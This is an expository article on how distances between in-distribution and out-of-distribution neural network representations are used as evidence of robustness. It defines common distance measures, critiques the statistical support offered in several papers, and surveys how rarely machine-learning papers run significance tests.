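# Testing robustness claims drawn from distances between in-distribution and out-of-distribution representations

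## What does a distance between representations claim about robustness?

A neural network processes an input layer by layer, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. An input's *representation* at a given layer is the list it produces there. To predict how a network will handle unfamiliar data, researchers often measure how far apart its representations of familiar inputs are, as a group, from those of unfamiliar inputs. They take a small distance as a sign of robustness, meaning that the network's accuracy holds up when the data change.

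Distances are appealing because they can be computed from unlabeled images, while measuring accuracy on new images requires someone to label them. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (Deng and Zheng, 2020) uses distances for this reason. But robustness concerns how many of a model's answers are right, and a distance only describes where the representations lie. "The representations are close, so the model is robust" can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

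Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, give the formal definition. If the network is a chain of layer functions $f^{(1)}, f^{(2)}, \dots$ and $X$ is a set of $N$ inputs, the representation at layer $l$ is the matrix

$$R = \left(f^{(l)} \circ \cdots \circ f^{(1)}\right)(X) \in \mathbb{R}^{N \times D},$$

with one row per input and one column for each of the layer's $D$ units. A layer of 512 units therefore places every input at a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a test set becomes a cloud of points. Most of the work on robustness uses the penultimate layer, the last one before the output.

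*In-distribution* (ID) data come from the same source as a network's training data but were not used to train it. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) data come from a different source. The less a network's accuracy drops from ID to OOD data, the more robust it is. In *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hazratian and Zia (2026) trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 95.3% of held-out CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Its accuracy was 88.5% on CIFAR-10.1 and 82.2% on CIFAR-10.2, two newer collections with the same classes. On CIFAR-10-C, which adds artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, its accuracy was 76.4% at the harshest setting. These are drops of 6.8, 13.1 and 18.9 percentage points.

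The same network thus has a separate robustness figure for each OOD set, so a robustness claim can be tested only if it names the set. These figures can vary widely. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) reports the accuracy gap (ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy, over the classes that both sets share) for a dozen classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The average gap was 0.23 on natural shifts, 0.33 on synthetic corruptions and 0.87 on a set of photographs collected to make ImageNet classifiers fail.

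### One network with two sets of inputs, or two networks with one

The *ID–OOD gap* measures the distance between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) representations inside a single network with fixed weights. A large related literature covers whether two networks represent the same inputs in the same way. The two topics are easy to confuse because they share almost all their vocabulary.

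Two common tools for comparing networks are centered kernel alignment (CKA) and the orthogonal Procrustes distance. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, define both. Let $A$ and $B$ hold the centred and normalised activations of two layers on the same $n$ inputs, one column per input. Then

$$d_{\text{CKA}}(A,B) = 1 - \frac{\|AB^\top\|_F^2}{\|AA^\top\|_F\,\|BB^\top\|_F}, \qquad d_{\text{Proc}}(A,B) = \min_{R^\top R = I} \|B - RA\|_F^2 ,$$

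where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries and $R$ is a rotation or reflection.

Neither CKA nor the Procrustes distance suits the ID–OOD gap. Both assume that column $i$ of $A$ and column $i$ of $B$ come from the same image. Ordinary photographs and sketches have no such pairing, so reordering the sketches changes the CKA value even though the data are the same. The Procrustes distance also rotates one cloud onto the other before comparing them. This makes sense for two networks, because their axes are unrelated. Within one network, however, the later layers apply the same fixed weights to both clouds, so a rotation of the OOD cloud is a real change that may well alter the predictions.

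The two comparisons come closest in Brown, Shapiro and colleagues' *Wild Comparisons*, which measures how similar networks are on OOD inputs. The similarity scores changed with the inputs, but the ordering of which networks resemble each other most changed little. This result is about similarity measures and doesn't give an ID–OOD gap for any of the networks. Two networks can be very similar on OOD inputs even when both get those inputs wrong.

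A single network does give matched pairs when the OOD inputs are altered copies of the ID inputs. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) added small perturbations, computed to cause errors, to handwritten digits and measured how far each digit's representation moved. They divided the average movement by the median distance between clean digits in the same network because raw distances are not comparable across networks.

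### The distances in use

Write $P$ for the distribution of ID representations and $Q$ for the distribution of OOD representations, with means $\mu_P, \mu_Q$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_P, \Sigma_Q$. (A covariance matrix records how widely a cloud spreads in each direction and how its coordinates vary together.)

**Fréchet distance.** The squared form, which papers often call simply the Fréchet distance, is

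$$\text{FD}^2 = \|\mu_P - \mu_Q\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_P + \Sigma_Q - 2\left(\Sigma_P^{1/2}\Sigma_Q\Sigma_P^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right).$$

The first term is the shift between the centres and the second is the mismatch in spread. The Fréchet distance became popular through *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), which used it to compare generated images with real ones. The formula uses only means and covariances, so two clouds with quite different shapes can have a distance of zero. It also combines the differences in all directions into one number, which can show that the clouds differ but not where. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split the distance between one set of generated images and real photographs into contributions from 2,048 directions, and found that one direction accounted for 24% of the total.

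**Mahalanobis distance.** This measures length in units of the cloud's own spread, so that a step in a direction where the data vary little counts for more. For a single input with representation $\phi(x)$, the squared distance to the mean $\mu_c$ of class $c$ is

$$d^2(x, \mu_c) = (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c),$$

and the usual OOD score takes the nearest class. With $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ in place of $\phi(x)$ and $\mu_c$, the same formula gives the distance between two clouds that share a covariance. The score rests on the assumption that each class forms a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud and that all classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that many networks violate this badly. One network with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet accepted 58.2% of the OOD images as familiar, at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.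 Another, with 84.5% accuracy, accepted only 31.3%. The more accurate classifier had the worse detector, and Müller and Hein trace much of the trouble to variation in the lengths of the representation vectors.

**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).** Choose a kernel $k(x,y)$, a function that scores the similarity of two points. Then

$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(X,X') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y),$$

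where $X, X'$ are independent draws from $P$ and $Y, Y'$ from $Q$. In words, it sets the average similarity within each group against the average similarity across the groups, as *Variable Selection in Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Interpretable Distribution Comparison* (2023) puts it. With a Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y) = \exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical, a guarantee that the Fréchet distance lacks. The price is a choice of the width $\sigma$.

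**Energy distance.** This does the same with plain Euclidean distances in place of similarities:

$$D_E(P,Q) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\| - \mathbb{E}\|X-X'\| - \mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|.$$

Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013) proved in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* that the energy distance is an MMD whose kernel is built from the distances between points.

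**Proxy A-distance.** Here a classifier does the measuring. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, describe the procedure: label every ID representation 0 and every OOD representation 1, train a classifier on part of this pooled set, and record its error rate $\varepsilon$ on the rest. Then

$$\hat d_A = 2(1 - 2\varepsilon).$$

The proxy A-distance is 0 when a classifier separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution representations no better than chance, and 2 when it makes no errors. The value depends on the classifier, so the distance can be small because a linear classifier missed a difference that a small neural network would find.

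### One shift, measured five ways

Suppose the representation has one dimension, ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written $N(0,1)$, and OOD values follow $N(0.5,1)$.

The squared Fréchet distance is $(0-0.5)^2 + (1 + 1 - 2) = 0.25$. The Mahalanobis distance between the two means is 0.5. The best possible classifier for telling ID from OOD labels everything above the midpoint, 0.25, as OOD. Its error rate is $\Phi(-\Delta/2)$, where $\Delta$ is the Mahalanobis distance and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. *High-dimensional quadratic classifiers in non-sparse settings* (2015) uses the same expression. Here $\Phi(-0.25) = 0.401$, so the classifier is right 59.9% of the time. The proxy A-distance is $2(1 - 2 \times 0.401)$, which is 0.39 using the unrounded error rate.

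Now multiply every activation in this layer by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten. The network's predictions stay exactly as they were. The distances do not all follow suit:

| Measure | Original scale | Activations × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Fréchet distance | 0.25 | 25 |
| Mahalanobis distance between means | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Energy distance | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 1 | 0.047 | 0.0085 |
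| Accuracy of the best ID/OOD classifier | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Although the two networks behave identically, the Fréchet distance has grown a hundredfold and the MMD has shrunk to less than a fifth of its original value. An MMD whose kernel width scales with the data would have stayed at 0.047. This is a concern for anyone who compares raw values across networks.

The 59.9% is the accuracy of a classifier that guesses which source an input came from. The network's accuracy at its actual task could be anything, because the example includes no information about that task.

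### p-values, power and effect size

A measured distance is almost never exactly zero. If you split one test set into two random halves, their representations will lie a small distance apart because each half is a finite sample. A significance test checks whether the observed distance is larger than random sampling alone would produce.

The test starts from a *null hypothesis*, the statement that there is no effect. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. By convention, researchers often reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it does not measure how large the difference is. The *effect size* is the size of the difference, such as the shift of 0.5 above or a fall of seven points in accuracy. *Power* is the probability that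 the test rejects the null hypothesis when there is a real effect of a stated size.

In the worked example, whether a test detects a shift depends on the sample size as well as the size of the shift. With 20 ID values and 20 OOD values, a standard two-sided test comparing their means at the 0.05 level detects the shift of 0.5 only about a third of the time. With 64 values on each side, the power rises to about 80%. If the shift is only 0.02, even the best classifier correctly labels a value as ID or OOD just 50.4% of the time, yet with 100,000 values on each side the test detects the shift more than 99% of the time.

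Liu and Gandy (2026) point out in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* that a test of whether two distributions are equal may give a high p-value only because the sample is small and the test has low power. They add that with enough real data, the p-value will in practice always become small enough to reject equality, since no two real sources match exactly.

### Four claims and their null hypotheses

| Claim | Null hypothesis to reject |
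|---|---|
| 1. ID and OOD representations differ | $P = Q$ |
| 2. The gap is negligible | $D(P,Q) \ge \theta$, for a margin $\theta$ fixed in advance |
| 3. The gap is smaller in model A than in model B | $D_A \ge D_B$ |
| 4. The gap, or another property of the representations, predicts OOD accuracy | The property and OOD accuracy have no association |

Claim 1 is the easiest to support and the least informative about robustness. A permutation test, which shuffles the ID and OOD labels to see what distances arise by chance, can often establish it with a few hundred inputs. But a perfectly robust classifier can still represent a photograph of a dog and a sketch of a dog differently, as long as it labels both as dogs.

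Researchers who want to argue *for* robustness usually need claim 2. The null hypothesis is then that the gap is at least as large as some margin $\theta$, and they must reject it. This is an equivalence test, long used in trials of whether a cheap drug works as well as an expensive one. A test of claim 1 that finds no significant gap is not a substitute. Ismalej and colleagues ran an MMD test between clean and perturbed digits and interpreted a p-value near 1 as a sign that the perturbation had left the representation "essentially unchanged". Because each perturbed digit is a near-copy of a clean one, the high p-value does indicate that the two sets resemble each other more than random halves of the pooled digits would, but it doesn't put an upper bound on the gap.

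Claim 3 concerns the difference between two distances. A significant gap in model B and no significant gap in model A do not establish it, because the two gaps may be nearly the same size and fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. The problem of scale in the table of distances also applies here. Even if A's gap were shown to be smaller, A might not be more robust. *Deep Residual Correction Network for Partial Domain Adaptation* (2020) attributes its method's better results on new data to a smaller proxy A-distance. But *Semi-supervised representation learning via dual autoencoders for domain adaptation* (2019) reports good results on four datasets, although the proxy A-distance rose on one, fell on another, and rose on some tasks and fell on others in the remaining two. Among the defended networks that Ismalej and colleagues trained, the type that lost the least accuracy to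 the attack it had trained against also had the representations that moved furthest under attack.

Only claim 4 mentions accuracy in its null hypothesis, so only it connects the geometry to robustness directly. Testing it requires many OOD accuracies, because a correlation across two or three points means very little. The claim also has two versions, which authors do not always distinguish. Deng and Zheng held one classifier fixed and varied the data. Across many synthetic test sets, they found a rank correlation of about −0.91 between Fréchet distance and accuracy, where −1 would mean that accuracy fell every time the distance rose. Guillory and colleagues found that this relationship does not hold reliably on natural data. Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Divergences*, likewise correlated twelve distance measures with the drop in performance of language-processing models,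 across 130 pairings of a training domain with a new one.

Hazratian and Zia instead fixed the OOD set and varied the network. They computed properties of the ID representations alone and correlated them with OOD accuracy across checkpoints saved while a network was training. One of these properties, a measure of how densely each class's nearest-neighbour graph is connected, had a rank correlation of −0.88 with OOD accuracy. Choosing between two networks requires this sort of evidence, whereas predicting which new datasets will give a single network trouble requires evidence like Deng and Zheng's. A strong result for either purpose is weak support for the other.

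*A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Khaitan and Banerjee, 2026) proposes the separation between classes inside a network as a proxy for its robustness. In one ImageNet classifier, average separation was 0.365 on ordinary photographs and 0.064 on artistic renderings of the same kinds of object. This is good evidence that the network treats the two sets differently. It could easily be mistaken for evidence that separation measures robustness, but testing that would require checking whether separation and OOD accuracy rise together across many networks. The choice of measure also matters. When Khaitan and Banerjee tried three alternatives, including energy distance, untrained networks sometimes scored as having better-separated classes than trained ones.

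## What evidence do such papers offer, and why is it seldom tested?

Khaitan and Banerjee compute class separation from the connections of a fully connected layer, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. Let $a_j$ be the activation of unit $j$, and $w_{ij}$ the weight of its connection to unit $i$ in the next layer. For a given image the connection carries the product $N_{ij} = w_{ij}a_j$. They count the connection as significant when this product is large relative to everything that arrives at unit $i$:

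$$S_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |N_{ij}| > n\sum_k N_{ik} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs to the layer. These ones and zeros form the *significance matrix*. The hypothesis is that training gives each class a few paths of its own, so that pictures of penguins and pictures of cheeseburgers make different connections significant.

As printed, the rule treats positive and negative totals very differently. Suppose a unit receives the products 4, −3 and 1. They add up to 2, the threshold is 3 × 2 = 6, and no connection passes. If all three signs are reversed, the total is −2, the threshold is −6, and every connection passes, because an absolute value always exceeds a negative number. With hundreds or thousands of inputs, the threshold for a positive total is so high that few connections pass unless the products nearly cancel. So the matrix mostly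 records whether each unit's total input is positive or negative. That could still help tell classes apart, but it is quite different from identifying a few important paths.

The next step turns the matrix into a description of a class. For each connection, take the share $p_{ij}$ of the class's images on which it is significant. This makes each connection a Bernoulli variable, in effect a coin that comes up 1 with probability $p_{ij}$. If a second class has shares $q_{ij}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two classes is

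$$\text{KL} = \sum_{i,j} \left[ p_{ij}\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} + (1-p_{ij})\ln\frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-q_{ij}} \right].$$

A connection that is significant for 90% of penguin images and 10% of cheeseburger images contributes 1.76 to the sum, while one at 55% and 45% contributes only 0.02. Their proxy for robustness is the mean inter-class KL, which averages this sum over pairs of classes. They computed it for three ImageNet classifiers, on ordinary photographs and on the artistic renderings in ImageNet-R.

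| Network | Untrained, ImageNet | Trained, ImageNet | Trained, ImageNet-R | Fall after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.0081 | 0.3650 | 0.0635 | 83% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0086 | 0.2271 | 0.0776 | 66% |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.0000 | 0.1211 | 0.0335 | 72% |

The evidence consists of these averages and heatmaps, which colour a grid of 50 sampled classes by the divergence between each pair. Each number comes from a single checkpoint, and the trained networks are publicly available. The evidence includes no confidence intervals or significance tests, and no accuracies alongside the separations.

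Separation fell in all three trained networks, as predicted, but if rises and falls were equally likely, this would happen one time in eight. A test that counts only directions can't reach the 0.05 level with three networks. The size of the falls is more persuasive, although the untrained networks complicate it. Between the same two image sets, separation rose from 0.0081 to 0.026 in the untrained InceptionV3 and fell from 0.0086 to 0.0031 in the untrained ResNet-50. These networks have no robustness to lose, yet their separation changed about threefold, as it did in the trained ResNet-50. The untrained changes are tiny in absolute terms, so without a reason to prefer differences or ratios, a reader can't say how surprising the trained result is. Some of the fall may also come from comparing different classes, since ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

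Khaitan and Banerjee also expected a robust network to have low entropy within each class, meaning that images of the same class have similar sets of significant connections. They write that entropy fell with training, but in their table it rose in all three networks, including from 0.043 to 0.299 in InceptionV3.

Khaitan and Banerjee's best evidence is a control in which they trained an InceptionV3 on ImageNet with randomly shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images but can't learn anything about the classes that would generalise to new images. Its separation was 0.0115, close to the untrained network's value and about a thirtieth of the properly trained one's. A small network on CIFAR-10 gave a similar result, with 0.0119 for shuffled labels against 0.2822 for real ones. They left the control out for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 because of the compute required. The control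 shows that the measure distinguishes a network that has learned something general from one that has not. It doesn't test whether the measure can rank two well-trained networks by robustness, which is a finer task. Khaitan and Banerjee are fairly modest about the measure, calling it a diagnostic that isn't meant to replace dedicated detectors of OOD inputs.

### One measure chosen from four

Khaitan and Banerjee tried three alternatives to the path-based measure: the KL divergence between the classes' average products, the KL divergence between the networks' output probabilities, and the energy distance between activations. They checked whether separation was higher in a trained network than in an untrained one, and higher with real labels than with shuffled ones. Only the path-based measure met both conditions in every case, and they concluded that it is the more meaningful diagnostic of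 robustness. The measure based on output probabilities failed only on ViT-B/32.

The expected pattern is used both to choose the measure and as evidence that the measure is valid. If each network's values fell in random order, a given measure would fit the pattern with probability 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in twelve, and at least one of four independent measures would fit it 29% of the time. A thirtyfold margin makes pure luck an unlikely explanation here. But the pattern concerns training, and no one tested which of the four measures best tracks OOD accuracy.

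Khaitan and Banerjee also did not test energy distance fairly. They list its two parts in separate columns, the mean distance $B$ between images of different classes and the mean distance $W$ between images of the same class, but they judge separation by $B$ alone. Averaged over pairs of equally weighted classes, the energy distance is $2(B-W)$. Dividing $B-W$ by $B$ removes the effect of overall scale.

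| Network | $B$ | $W$ | $2(B-W)$ | $(B-W)/B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3, untrained | 13.61 | 13.38 | 0.457 | 1.7% |
| InceptionV3, shuffled labels | 29.63 | 29.31 | 0.626 | 1.1% |
| InceptionV3, trained | 15.71 | 15.53 | 0.367 | 1.2% |
| ResNet-50, untrained | 21.06 | 20.67 | 0.780 | 1.9% |
| ResNet-50, trained | 13.70 | 13.28 | 0.848 | 3.1% |
| ViT-B/32, untrained | 30.85 | 28.13 | 5.44 | 8.8% |
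| ViT-B/32, trained | 24.32 | 18.12 | 12.39 | 25.5% |

$B$ shows training separating the classes in InceptionV3 and pushing them together in the other two networks, while energy distance shows the opposite in all three. The network trained on shuffled labels still scores above the properly trained InceptionV3 on energy distance, but drops just below it once scale is removed. Energy distance therefore still doesn't fit the expected pattern, but now only because of InceptionV3.

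The InceptionV3 figures are also fragile. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so a within-class average that included each image's zero distance to itself would be 2% too low, which is more than the difference between the two columns for that network. With an interval around each of 0.457 and 0.367, readers could have judged whether their order matters.

### Distances and plots elsewhere

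Other papers vary in the evidence they offer to support a distance. Karatsiolis and Kamilaris (2025), in *Domain Adaptation via Feature Refinement*, adapt a network to corrupted images without using labels for them. They report that the Fréchet distance between clean and corrupted representations "decreases significantly", but they run no statistical test. The distance fell from 6,243 to 8.9 for brightness changes and from 340 to 41 for zigzag lines drawn over the image. However, the before and after figures come from two different networks, so the reduction may reflect clean and corrupted representations being closer together, smaller activations or both. Their case for robustness doesn't depend on the distance, because they also measured accuracy on the corrupted images. They averaged the accuracies over five runs, whereas each distance is a single value.

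*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) measures the Fréchet distance between training recordings and field recordings for several datasets, using embeddings from the Perch v2 model. Across datasets, this distance had rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.43 with the gains from two variants of adversarial training, which exposes a network to deliberately disturbed inputs. A correlation of 0.75 is significant at the 0.05 level with eight datasets, while 0.43 needs about 22. The variant with the weaker correlation gave the larger gains in accuracy.

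Standard errors can let readers roughly judge whether a difference is more than noise, even without a formal test. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) examines how widely a language model's internal vectors spread out, and compares groups of questions with different shares of correct answers. In one of its tables, a model with 8 billion parameters had a mean dispersion of 0.0762 where 30% of answers were correct and 0.0893 where all were correct, a difference of about eight standard errors. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the means were 0.1901 and 0.1938, about one and a half standard errors apart. The paper describes the trend as the same in all cases, but this smallest model adds little evidence for it.

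At the other extreme, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) report p-values below $10^{-119}$ in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*. They gave 10,000 mathematics problems to one language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that its last internal vector concentrates on fewer coordinates as the problems get harder. With that many problems, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce such a small p-value. Difficulty would then account for about 5% of the variation in concentration between problems, which is consistent with their remark that the effect is noisy on individual examples. They found similar trends in other model families. The p-value is evidence about new problems given to the same trained model, but not about how a retrained model would behave.

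Many papers offer a plot instead of a number. The usual method is t-SNE, which places high-dimensional points on a plane in a way meant to keep close neighbours together. Some authors look for overlap between data sources in the plot, and others look for separation between classes. In *JMT-YOLO* (2026), on object detection, familiar and unfamiliar inputs mix with "blurred boundaries", which the paper takes as a sign of better generalisation. *Domain-Shift Aware Neural Networks for Unbalance Characterization in Rotating Systems* (2026) also looks for overlap, between two sets of machine measurements. *Selectivity Matters* (2026), on networks of academic citations, and *Semantic Bridging Domains* (2026), on photographs, look for sharp gaps between classes. *DARE* (2026), on microscope slides of tissue, looks for both. The two patterns are compatible, but either can occur without the other,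 so an author who hasn't said beforehand which one matters can usually interpret some feature of the plot as favourable.

| Paper | Distance or plot | Claim drawn from it | Independent replicates | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karatsiolis and Kamilaris | Fréchet distance, 2-D plots | Better-aligned features | One value per corruption and method | None |
| *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* | Fréchet distance per class | Tracks gains from adversarial training | One value per dataset | Rank correlation |
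| *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* | Spread of vectors | Signals hard questions under shift | Three models | Standard errors |
| Jin and colleagues | Sparsity of last vector | Harder inputs give sparser vectors | One checkpoint per model | Correlation tests and paired t-test over inputs |
| *DARE* | t-SNE | Smaller gap between hospitals' slide collections | One network per method | None for the plot |
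| *JMT-YOLO* | t-SNE | Better generalisation | One network per method | None for the plot |
| *Selectivity Matters* | t-SNE | "Robust generalization capabilities" | One network per method | None for the plot |
| *Domain-Shift Aware Neural Networks for Unbalance Characterization in Rotating Systems* | t-SNE | Confirms that alignment works | One network per plot | None for the plot |
| *Semantic Bridging Domains* | t-SNE | "Strong empirical support" for handling shift | One network per method | None for the plot |

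A t-SNE plot is weak evidence for such claims. Earlier theory established that t-SNE displays compact, well-separated clusters when the data contain them, but *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) finds that clusters in the plot do not imply clusters in the data. In one of its examples, the plot shows two distinct clusters even though a third of the input points are outliers. The paper also proves that slightly changing the distances between inputs can produce a very different plot. Two networks with nearly the same geometry could therefore yield one plot that looks aligned and another that looks fragmented.

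Some authors do use the plots carefully. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) includes plots from both t-SNE and a similar method, UMAP, and warns that such methods do not preserve exact geometry. It treats the compact clusters as consistent with ID accuracies it had already measured, all above 93%, so the plots illustrate a result that does not depend on them.

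### How often machine-learning papers run tests

Nobody appears to have counted how often papers on representation distance and robustness test their claims. The nine papers in the table were chosen as examples, so they can't be used to estimate how common testing is. Counts exist for neighbouring fields, and most are low.

The largest recent survey is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), in which 29 reviewers read 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these papers, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In medical imaging, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 347 papers from one 2023 conference. More than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the papers on classifying images and 10% of those on segmenting them (outlining organs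 or tumours, for example) ran a significance test. The median gain in accuracy was one percentage point on a median test set of 500 images. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues estimate that detecting a gain that small would require a test set at least eight times larger.

Older counts are similar. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) searched the 194 papers accepted at a 2017 machine-learning conference. Eleven contained the phrase "confidence interval", and another eleven contained a term related to hypothesis testing. Both figures are upper limits, since a paper can mention a test without running one. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined 97 experiments in which people rated the output of language systems. Authors reported some form of significance test in 24% of them and marked the best result in bold or with a star in 63%.

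The count closest to work on internal representations comes from *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), which assessed 30 projects in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers. About 80% of the projects failed at least one check of coherence between claims and evidence. Among the checks for consistency, the most common failure was missing statistical significance. The sample is small, and AI agents produced 20 of the 30 projects, so it provides little evidence about the habits of human researchers.

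Statistical testing has become more common in research on SMOTE, a technique for balancing a dataset by creating artificial examples of a rare class. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews 71 studies of the technique. The share without any statistical test fell from 64% before 2010 to 17% since 2021, and 73% of all the studies used one. However, 19 of the 71 ran pairwise tests with no correction for multiple comparisons, although they typically compared the new method with six competitors. In many cases, researchers also ran the test on the same data they had used to choose their settings.

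### Why researchers skip the test

A test needs a null hypothesis, and researchers have not agreed on one for representations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) discusses this problem. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond to emotion. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the effect in BERT, a language model, with random weights. With 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple classifier trained on the random network's activations could still predict better than chance whether a review was positive.

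An obvious remedy is to compare each finding with the result from a random network. *Dead Salmons* lists several other nulls, each suited to a different question: resetting one block of layers, shuffling the labels, rotating the representation at random, or using a half-trained checkpoint. Random rotation, at least, is no use for testing an ID–OOD gap, because rotating both sets of representations together leaves every distance between points unchanged. Researchers must also first decide what counts as an effect. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) notes that two rewordings of a question can both move a language model's internal state a long way while only one changes its answer. One researcher might test whether the state moved and another whether the answer changed, and both would call it a test of robustness. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), which gives an outside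 view from statisticians, also finds no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation of a network is complete or general, and notes that many findings rest on small sets of examples.

The reason authors give most readily is the compute that testing requires. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which trains AI agents to do research, reports no hypothesis tests because repeating full training runs was "not feasible under our compute budget". This is a real obstacle for a claim about a training method, since measuring how much the results vary from run to run takes new runs. It's a weaker excuse for a claim about one existing network. *Dead Salmons* notes that several of its nulls need no retraining and at most a single pass through the network. With $B$ random draws the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 draws are enough to get below 0.05. Papers that do include extra runs don't always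 report their spread. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) ran every method with three seeds (the numbers that fix a run's randomness) but reported averages and best results without error bars.

Dependence between data points is a more technical difficulty, and a test that ignores it can be worse than no test. The *unit of replication* is whatever must vary independently for a test to be valid. Passing 10,000 images through one network gives 10,000 units for a claim about that network, but only one for a claim about the method that trained it. Suppose two training methods are equally good, with an average accuracy of 80%, and accuracy varies by chance between training runs with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. A researcher trains one network with each method, tests each network on a separate set of 10,000 images, and runs a standard test that treats the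 images as the only source of chance. The test will find a significant difference between the methods about 47% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

The same problem affects pairs of classes. The 200 classes of ImageNet-R form 19,900 pairs, but each class appears in 199 of them, so a t-test over pairs would badly overstate the evidence. Successive checkpoints of one training run, such as those that Hazratian and Zia correlated with OOD accuracy, are also related. Some authors, such as Ding and colleagues, recognized the problem and chose not to compute p-values that would have been invalid.

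Much of this work is also exploratory, meant to find something worth explaining, and *Dead Salmons* explicitly exempts such work from its demands. That seems right, as long as the wording is exploratory too. Khaitan and Banerjee's "diagnostic" mostly meets that condition, but "confirming" and "strong empirical support", both used to describe t-SNE plots, do not. The data used to choose a measure also can't be used to test it, so someone who tries four measures and keeps the one that looks right needs new networks to test it on.

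Finally, reviewers seldom insist on testing. In a checklist attached to conference papers, authors state whether they report error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments behind their main claims. Any of the three is enough for a "yes", and authors may also answer "no" and give a reason. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) answers "no", explaining that all its error bars are much smaller than its effects and that all its effects are statistically significant. This may well be true, but readers must trust a calculation that the paper could have included.

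Many researchers also misunderstand the tests, which adds to the problem. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019) surveyed 55 researchers in language processing. Of these, 86% were fairly or completely confident that they could interpret a p-value, but only a small percentage correctly answered a basic question about p-values.

### Should they be running significance tests at all?

Some researchers leave out p-values on principle. In a 2016 statement, the American Statistical Association warned that a p-value measures neither the size of an effect nor its importance, and that scientific conclusions should not rest only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. *NLPStatTest* (2020) applies similar reasoning to language processing. It recommends estimating the effect size as well as the p-value, and checking in advance that the test set is large enough to give adequate power.

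The objection is stronger for distances between representations because, as Liu and Gandy observed, a test with a large enough sample will always reject equality between two real sources. Jin and colleagues' $10^{-119}$, for example, looks overwhelming, but the correlation behind it may be modest. On this view, Khaitan and Banerjee lose nothing by not testing whether 0.3650 differs from 0.0635, because readers need to know how large the fall is and roughly how a fall of that size affects accuracy.

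One could also replace the p-value with the probability that the new method is no better than its rival, given the published results, which is closer to what readers want to know. *False Promises*, by Christodoulou and colleagues, estimates that this probability is above 5% for 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. When the calculation starts from no prior opinion about the methods, its formula closely resembles that of an ordinary test, but the result is a probability about the claim itself, which a p-value is not.

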